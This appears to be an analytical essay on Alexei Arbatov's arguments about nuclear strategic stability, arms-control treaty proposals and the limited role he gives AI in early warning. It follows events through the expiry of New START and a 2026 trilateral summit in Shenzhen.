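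Arbatov thinks a preemptive strike would be disastrous for Russia. It would do more damage to the United States than a purely retaliatory strike, but the American response would still be fatal. If Washington also adopted a policy of preemption, each government would try to fire first in any serious crisis. He considers launch on warning only "slightly less dangerous" than preemption.

If short flight times make launch on warning unworkable, Russia can still choose not to preempt and rely on submarines and mobile launchers that survive an attack, as Arbatov has long recommended. Preemption makes more sense to leaders who think they must use their silo missiles, or who fear that the first salvo will kill everyone able to order retaliation.

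The Soviet Union tried to solve the second problem with a system called Perimeter. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, Perimeter would check for a response from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack. If none came, it would give local commanders authority to launch and send up communication rockets to pass on the order. Experts disagree about exactly how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. A system like this reduces the pressure to strike early, because leaders know that retaliation does not depend on their survival, but it also hands part of the decision to a machine.

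### Artificial intelligence

Arbatov says much less about AI than about the other technologies. His March 2019 essay, which sets out most of the argument about early warning, does not mention AI. *A New Era of Arms Control* mentions it twice, both times in connection with drones. He first says that more powerful uncrewed aircraft and vessels could operate using AI. His examples of uncrewed weapons are long-range American drones and Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo. Later he briefly discusses how a treaty might cover such weapons, and adds that uncrewed aircraft do not yet play a significant role in the strategic balance.

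In the same essay, Arbatov cites Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defense minister, who said in September 2019 that the current level of automation created "a high probability of error" in military command and control. Arbatov reads this as an implicit admission that automated command systems could make a local conflict escalate uncontrollably. But Shoigu was talking about automation in general, and Arbatov does not explain what kind of error he means or how it would reach the leaders who decide on a launch.

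His later remarks add little on this point. Speaking to Anufriev in 2024, he listed nuclear, conventional, cyber and directed-energy weapons as threats to Russia's warning system. His 2025 essay on the Golden Dome mentions that satellites would use AI to find and intercept missiles. He also edited *Arms control in the new military-political and technological conditions* (2020), a multi-author IMEMO volume that covers military digital technologies and space weapons, but its contributors' work is not evidence of his own views on AI.

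Arbatov suggested at the Primakov Readings, a conference in Moscow, on 25 June 2024 that the multipolar world could slide into "nuclear chaos" unless Russia and the United States resumed their dialogue on strategic stability, Dmitry Antonov reported for Reuters. Arbatov thought they should resume it after the war in Ukraine. His warning, as reported, was about the lack of dialogue, not about AI.

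Someone at the conference asked Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of AI competition. Ryabkov said that Russia's recent work on nuclear deterrence would protect it "for decades to come". According to Reuters' *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era*, he also said there was a danger that the West might make a mistake, and that "we will try not to." His answer treats AI mainly as something an adversary might use against Russia and does not address whether Russia's own systems might mislead its leaders.

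Arbatov's argument about AI is therefore thin. He identifies automated command as a danger but does not explain how a machine's error could lead to a nuclear launch. Others say more about this. Stefanovich expects AI to help analyze data from warning satellites and radars, and proposes that governments be more open about this use. The PIR Center chapter argues that AI could make early warning and retaliation more reliable, but could also improve missile defenses and the targeting of nuclear forces. It argues that the harmful effects are more likely if the major powers do not communicate.

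According to Horowitz, a launch-detection algorithm could make such errors because militaries would have to train it on simulated attacks, as there are too few real ones to learn from. An adversary might also deceive or hack it. And an officer in Petrov's position might stop checking its conclusions, a tendency known as automation bias. In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid had not flagged, and they followed its advice even when completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

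AI could also help find the submarines and mobile launchers on which retaliation depends. This would threaten stability in Arbatov's sense more directly than anything he says about drones. He noted in March 2019 that the Pentagon wanted to "locate, track, and target" the mobile missiles of regional adversaries, and that Russia saw itself as a target too. He did not connect this with AI. Horowitz doubts that tracking would be enough for a disarming strike. A launcher may move before a weapon can reach it, and underwater sensors would need better batteries and communications.

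He accepts that the risk will grow if AI advances faster than most experts expect. Researchers in the 2017 survey he cites thought, on average, that it would take about 45 years for AI to do mathematical research, but AI systems already do it. Even so, faster progress in AI does not remove the physical obstacles to tracking submarines.

Horowitz also thinks AI might make nuclear war less likely. Militaries want reliable weapons and do not like to give up control of them. Software that recognized an attack sooner could give leaders back some of the minutes that faster missiles take away. He admits there is little evidence about how these effects will balance out, because militaries have only begun to use AI in nuclear systems. His main prediction is that countries less confident in their ability to retaliate will be more tempted by automation and take more risks with AI. He thinks this may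 help explain Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers.

If Horowitz is right, the fears of a disarming strike that Arbatov and Dvorkin have spent years trying to calm could also affect how Russia uses AI. A leader who wrongly believes that a conventional attack could destroy most of his nuclear forces has a reason to accept an unreliable algorithm if he expects it to speed up his response.

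In November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that Russia, China and the United States were negotiating a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Their presidents met in Shenzhen the following week and issued a declaration. The points of agreement listed in Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) do not include AI. The presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day, Kommersant reported, Ryabkov said that there were no grounds yet for formal talks on nuclear arms control, and that it would be rash to reduce stability to nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing.

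## Which technologies Arbatov would limit by treaty, and how

Seven years earlier, Arbatov had reached a view close to Ryabkov's, but he took it as a reason for more treaties. In March 2019, Arbatov still used the 1990 aim of removing incentives for a first nuclear strike. By October, in *A New Era of Arms Control*, he wanted to widen that aim to "no incentives for any use of nuclear weapons".

The old formula covered only a massive nuclear attack meant to disarm the other side or to preempt such an attack. Under the new one, a conventional missile that threatens nuclear forces is destabilizing because it gives the threatened country a reason to use nuclear weapons first. The same applies to missile defenses, space weapons and cyber weapons that would support an attack on those forces. Arbatov also considers the fear of losing a conventional war destabilizing, because it might tempt a government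 to use a few nuclear weapons to stop the enemy's advance. Strategic stability therefore depends partly on where armies are stationed. He wants Russia and NATO to reduce their conventional forces and move them apart, as the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe did.

Taken literally, "any use" is too broad, because it includes retaliation, which each side must be willing to carry out for deterrence to work. Arbatov corrected this in 2020 in *New Technologies and the Future of Arms Control System*, which refers instead to incentives for first use, whether massive or limited. Even this standard is hard to meet, because almost any conventional advantage gives the weaker side some reason to threaten nuclear use, and no treaty could remove every such advantage.

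### The proposed limits

The table combines the proposals in Arbatov's 2019 essay with details from his 2020 article.

| Technology | Limit | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Air-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 km | Count nuclear and conventional missiles under the ceiling on strategic warheads | Airfield inspections, as under START I and START II |
| Ground-launched missiles with ranges above 500 km, including the nuclear-powered Burevestnik | Ban or cap | On-site inspections, as under the INF Treaty |
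| Cruise missiles on ships and submarines | No cap at first; advance notice when many vessels carrying them make an unscheduled departure | Notifications only |
| Hypersonic gliders | Count under the ceilings for ballistic missiles, whatever the warhead | Same as for the missiles that launch them |
| Anti-satellite weapons | No more tests against real targets in space | Not specified |
| Cyber attacks on strategic command networks | Mutual pledge not to carry them out | None |
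| Drones and autonomous weapons | Classify by delivery vehicle and maximum tested range | Depends on the vehicle |
| Poseidon nuclear torpedo | Cap, or cancel in return for concessions | Same as for submarine-launched ballistic missiles |
| Tactical nuclear weapons | Move to central storage and close forward depots, after a new treaty on conventional forces | Not specified |

The proposal for air-launched missiles would have the most immediate effect. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry up to 20 missiles and bombs. The treaty's ceiling of 1,550 warheads therefore allowed each country about 2,100 to 2,200 weapons. If a new treaty kept the ceiling but counted the weapons bombers carry, each side would have to give up 550 to 650 weapons. Counting conventional missiles too would require larger cuts, and inspectors would not have to tell nuclear missiles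 from conventional ones.

Opponents say the great powers need conventional missiles for local wars. Arbatov replies that these powers fired hundreds at most in Yugoslavia, Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and Syria, and that only a war between great powers would require thousands. The war in Ukraine has made this reply much weaker. Russian heavy bombers have flown many missions against Ukrainian cities, and a government that expects to fight such a war will not want to give up a nuclear warhead for each conventional missile.

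Gliders are easier to include in a treaty, once the parties agree on a definition. Russia set the precedent by declaring that its Avangard glider counted as an intercontinental missile under New START.

Arbatov proposes much less for missiles at sea. Ships fire cruise missiles from the same launchers as air defense missiles, and submarines can fire them from torpedo tubes, so inspectors cannot count cruise missiles by counting launchers. The notices he proposes would make a surprise attack from the sea harder to prepare, but would not reduce the missiles' ability to carry one out. The notices would matter most in a crisis, when navies have the strongest reasons to hide where their ships are going.

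The ban on anti-satellite tests is similarly modest. Other countries could usually detect a violation that destroyed a satellite, because it would leave debris, but they would have more trouble detecting a test of a laser or a jammer. Arbatov expects the ban to protect early-warning satellites, although he also writes that the great powers' interceptors cannot reach the high orbits these satellites use. The ban would therefore mainly prevent countries from proving that a new weapon could reach those orbits.

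He thinks the two countries can hope for no more than a pledge on cyber attacks. He compares it with their earlier promise not to aim missiles at each other. Neither side can check that promise, but he believes it has had a calming political effect. Relying on such a pledge is hard to reconcile with his insistence elsewhere that no government will simply trust an opponent's word. The pledge might still be useful because it would bind a government's own agencies, some of which might otherwise break into the other side's command networks just to see whether they could.

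In 2020 Arbatov called the effect of artificial intelligence on strategic stability at least as unpredictable as that of cyber weapons. But he argued that a treaty could limit an autonomous weapon by its vehicle, basing, range and warhead, regardless of its software. This approach works for Poseidon, which inspectors could count as they count submarine missiles, but not for software that analyzes warning data or advises commanders, because that software has no delivery vehicle to count.

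Arbatov doubts that Poseidon is worth building and would consider canceling it in exchange for "some concessions from the other side". He doesn't specify the concessions, but limits on missile defense would be a natural choice, since Soviet engineers began work on the predecessors of Poseidon and Avangard in the 1980s to get around American defenses. There is a precedent from 1972, when the Soviet Union accepted limits on its missiles and the United States accepted limits on its missile defenses.

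### Whether treaties absorbed earlier shocks

Arbatov's confidence comes largely from history. He argues that the arms treaties have already dealt with technologies more disruptive than today's.

In the early 1970s the United States, followed by the Soviet Union, began putting several warheads on each missile, which made a disarming strike conceivable. The number of warheads grew fivefold. Negotiators had tried to stop this at the last moment, during the SALT I talks that ended in 1972, but failed. Verification looked hopeless because satellites could detect missile silos but not how many warheads were on the missiles inside.

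In 1979, the next treaty, SALT II, partly solved the problem by capping the number of multiple-warhead missiles at 1,200 and limiting how many warheads each type could carry. The United States never ratified it, but both countries observed it until the end of 1986. START I then allowed inspectors to examine the front ends of missiles and required each side to share its flight-test data. Arbatov writes that by the time of New START, the number of strategic warheads had fallen to roughly its level before multiple warheads appeared. This decline is strong evidence that treaties can reverse a technological change, but it took two decades to reach START I, and both countries had built thousands of the weapons by then.

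Past agreements limited some cruise missiles but not others. The INF Treaty eliminated those launched from the ground, and START I limited those on bombers. For nuclear cruise missiles at sea, the two sides agreed on a cap of 880, with no verification beyond notifications. Arbatov stresses that neither side ever broke it. But in the autumn of 1991, within months of that agreement, both presidents ordered nuclear cruise missiles off surface ships and attack submarines, so neither navy had much reason to exceed the cap. The agreement left out conventional missiles, which are now his main concern at sea. Arbatov acknowledges that even in the 1990s, the best years of arms control, the two countries found no way to tell nuclear and conventional sea-launched missiles apart or to verify a limit on their total number.

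His third example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan to defend the United States with ground- and space-based interceptors, lasers and particle beams. Arbatov considers it a greater technological revolution than all of today's innovations combined, and rejects the popular idea that it was a bluff. Congress gave it $14.7 billion between 1985 and 1989. The Reagan administration maintained that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed tests of the new weapons in space, but a Senate committee under Sam Nunn reviewed the negotiating record and concluded that it did not. The treaty survived, and the United States wound the program down.

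Arbatov calls this a historic victory for arms control, but the episode supports his case less well than the history of multiple warheads does. He also credits the outcome to Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of détente and to opposition from Congress and American allies, and he writes that the United States never managed to make a space-based defense work. Tests of weapons that nobody can yet build are easier to restrain than missiles already in service.

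According to Arbatov, governments could never agree to limit the accuracy, explosive yield or flight time of nuclear weapons. They also found no way to distinguish nuclear from conventional versions of dual-use systems, and they did not control tactical nuclear weapons, anti-satellite weapons, directed-energy weapons or defenses against aircraft and submarines. He now wants treaties to address much of what the earlier ones left out. The history supports his proposals for gliders and bomber weapons, which resemble things that inspectors have counted before, but it gives little reason for optimism about cruise missiles at sea or attacks on satellites.

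Arbatov also disputes the common claim that weapons now develop too fast for diplomacy. Most strategic weapons take decades to become important, so negotiators have time to limit them. For example, the Soviet Union tested its satellite interceptors more than 20 times between 1967 and 1982, and American engineers tried to develop a nuclear-powered cruise missile in the 1960s. He thinks negotiators spent the years after 1997 making small changes to old agreements because nuclear war seemed unthinkable. His argument that diplomacy can keep up is convincing for missiles, but less so for software, which a military can change without building or testing a new vehicle.

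### The case against bilateral treaties

Sergei Karaganov, honorary chairman of Russia's Council on Foreign and Defense Policy, is the best-known Russian opponent of this approach. In *Taking a New Look at Nuclear Peace*, Karaganov (2017) argued that nuclear weapons would be an "unspeakable evil" if used, but that their existence had saved the world during the Cold War and was doing so again.

He and Dmitry Suslov developed the argument in a 2019 article that Arbatov quotes at length. They wrote that conventional weapons were acquiring strategic capabilities and that the line between them and nuclear weapons was disappearing. Precise missiles could destroy launchers, better satellites could find mobile ones, and cyber weapons could disable command systems. They argued that numerical parity had lost its military meaning because nobody could say how many ordinary missiles one hypersonic missile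 was worth. They added that Russia and the United States no longer planned their nuclear forces solely against each other, so further cuts were impossible unless other nuclear powers took part.

Karaganov and Suslov wanted governments to work together to strengthen nuclear deterrence instead of trying to overcome it through disarmament. They defined "multilateral strategic stability" as a state of relations that rules out any military clash, deliberate or not, between the great nuclear powers. To achieve it, they proposed broad discussions among Russia, China and the United States, without aiming for quick agreements.

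Arbatov also cites a 2018 essay by the foreign policy scholar Andrey Kortunov, *The End of the Bipolar World*, for the claims that a world of several powers needs multilateral agreements and that the newest weapons do not fit traditional arms control.

Arbatov calls this school "nuclear revisionism" and considers it more dangerous than the "revanchists" who openly believe a nuclear war can be won. The revisionists give politicians a respectable reason to avoid difficult negotiations, which he thinks clears the way for the revanchists' arms race. The charge is somewhat unfair to people who share his fear of escalation. His own wider definition also moves toward theirs, since both treat a conventional war between nuclear powers as a nuclear danger. But unlike Karaganov and Suslov, he ties his definition to limits on particular weapons.

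Arbatov's technical replies vary in strength. He points out that the most powerful conventional bomb explodes with the force of 10 tons of TNT, against 300 tons for the lowest setting of the American B61-12 nuclear bomb. He adds that without an effective missile defense to overcome, an ordinary missile does the same job as a hypersonic one, so a treaty can count them equally. He also argues that a reconnaissance satellite in low orbit passes over the same area only once in more than ten hours, so the usual three or four could not find Russia's 170 mobile missiles at the same moment. If the United States suddenly launched many more, he says, Russia would take this as a warning of attack. This argument was reasonable in 2020, but it would fail against a large permanent network, because the satellites would already be in orbit when a crisis began.

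In discussing multilateral treaties, Arbatov argues that a government limits its nuclear weapons only in exchange for limits that reduce the threat from another country. The two countries must deter each other but be neither allies nor at war. Their forces must also be roughly equal, not because deterrence requires it, but because neither government will sign a treaty that confirms the other's advantage. They need comparable weapons to limit, and each must be able to check that the other complies.

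Russia and the United States met these conditions, but most other pairs of nuclear powers do not. India worries about China and Pakistan, so it has no reason to exchange cuts with France. If China demanded parity with the two larger powers, they would have to cut their strategic weapons by a factor of seven or eight or accept China's right to increase its own by as much.

Arbatov sketched a treaty between Russia, the United States and China. It would place strategic weapons and land-based missiles with ranges above 500 km under one ceiling, so that China could build more strategic weapons if it gave up some of its many shorter-range missiles. He warned that Moscow and Washington would have to make bigger concessions than Beijing, and doubted they were ready to.

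China's arsenal has since about doubled to more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Arbatov is still right that China is far from parity. But his claim that Russia and the United States can keep limiting their weapons without China gets weaker as China's arsenal grows, because Washington will be less willing to accept a ceiling based on Russia's forces alone.

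### From the INF Treaty to Shenzhen

The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying the 9M729, a cruise missile that exceeded the permitted range. Moscow complained that American missile defense launchers in Romania and Poland could fire Tomahawks. Arbatov calls these accusations a pretext and says inspectors could have settled them quickly. He supported a Russian proposal for a moratorium in Europe on the missiles the treaty had banned, provided that both sides allowed inspections of the disputed systems. The two sides never agreed on those inspections.

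Arbatov also urged the two governments to extend New START for five years and use the time to negotiate a successor. They extended it in February 2021 but did not negotiate a successor. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

By 2024 Arbatov favored resuming the strategic dialogue after the war in Ukraine, although in 2019 he had called it absurd to freeze talks because some weapons were hard to control. The two positions are compatible, since he had always said that arms control works between countries that are neither allies nor in a military confrontation. But New START was due to expire in February 2026 whether or not the war had ended, and he noted in his 2025 essay for the Russian International Affairs Council that the two countries could not extend it again.

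His explanation of the crisis had also changed somewhat. In 2020 Arbatov wrote that its main causes were the attitudes and priorities of political leaders, and that new weapons and the changing nuclear balance only complicated it. In 2025, *Nuclear Disarmament as a Vanishing Scenery* named advanced weapons and a changing world order as causes alongside the sharp rise in tension between the great powers. Arbatov thus accepted part of his opponents' explanation of the crisis, but not their solution. He also repeated his warning of nuclear chaos and added that a multipolar world places much higher demands on arms control.

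Before New START expired, Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing its limits without its verification regime (Sokov, 2026). President Trump said the offer sounded "like a good idea" but never officially followed up (The Moscow Times, 2026). In January he said, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty expired on 5 February, and hours later the Pentagon announced that the United States and Russia would resume the high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021.

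Some analysts thought the loss of New START mattered little. The Norway-based scholar Baev (2026), in *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, argued that traditional "bean-counting" did not help prevent nuclear war. He added that the treaty did not cover Russia's Tu-22M3 bombers or its new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik. These gaps are a fair criticism of New START, but a weak one of Arbatov's proposals, because his limit on ground-launched missiles would cover the Oreshnik.

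The United States wanted a "modernized" agreement but had not decided who should join it. Trump said he would make a deal with Russia without China, while one of his officials suggested that the administration preferred a multilateral approach, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. In August, Kommersant reported that the two countries were not discussing the matter and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told reporters in October that the absence of any treaty framework was "extremely dangerous", Vesti reported.

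The Shenzhen summit on 19 November did not change this. Reuters reported that the three presidents did not commit to reducing their arsenals, and Putin said that their declaration set no ambitious goals. Lotz (2026), in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, likewise found no immediate concrete breakthrough. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told AP that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

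The open-ended dialogue that the presidents promised is close to what Karaganov and Suslov proposed in 2019. Arbatov argued at the time that a decade of similar discussions had achieved nothing. Treaty negotiations might have done no better, since poor relations could have made them fail too. Karaganov has moved further from disarmament. The day after the summit, he told Vesti that abolishing nuclear weapons was a "beautiful madness" and that governments should resume nuclear tests to restore the fear of using such weapons.
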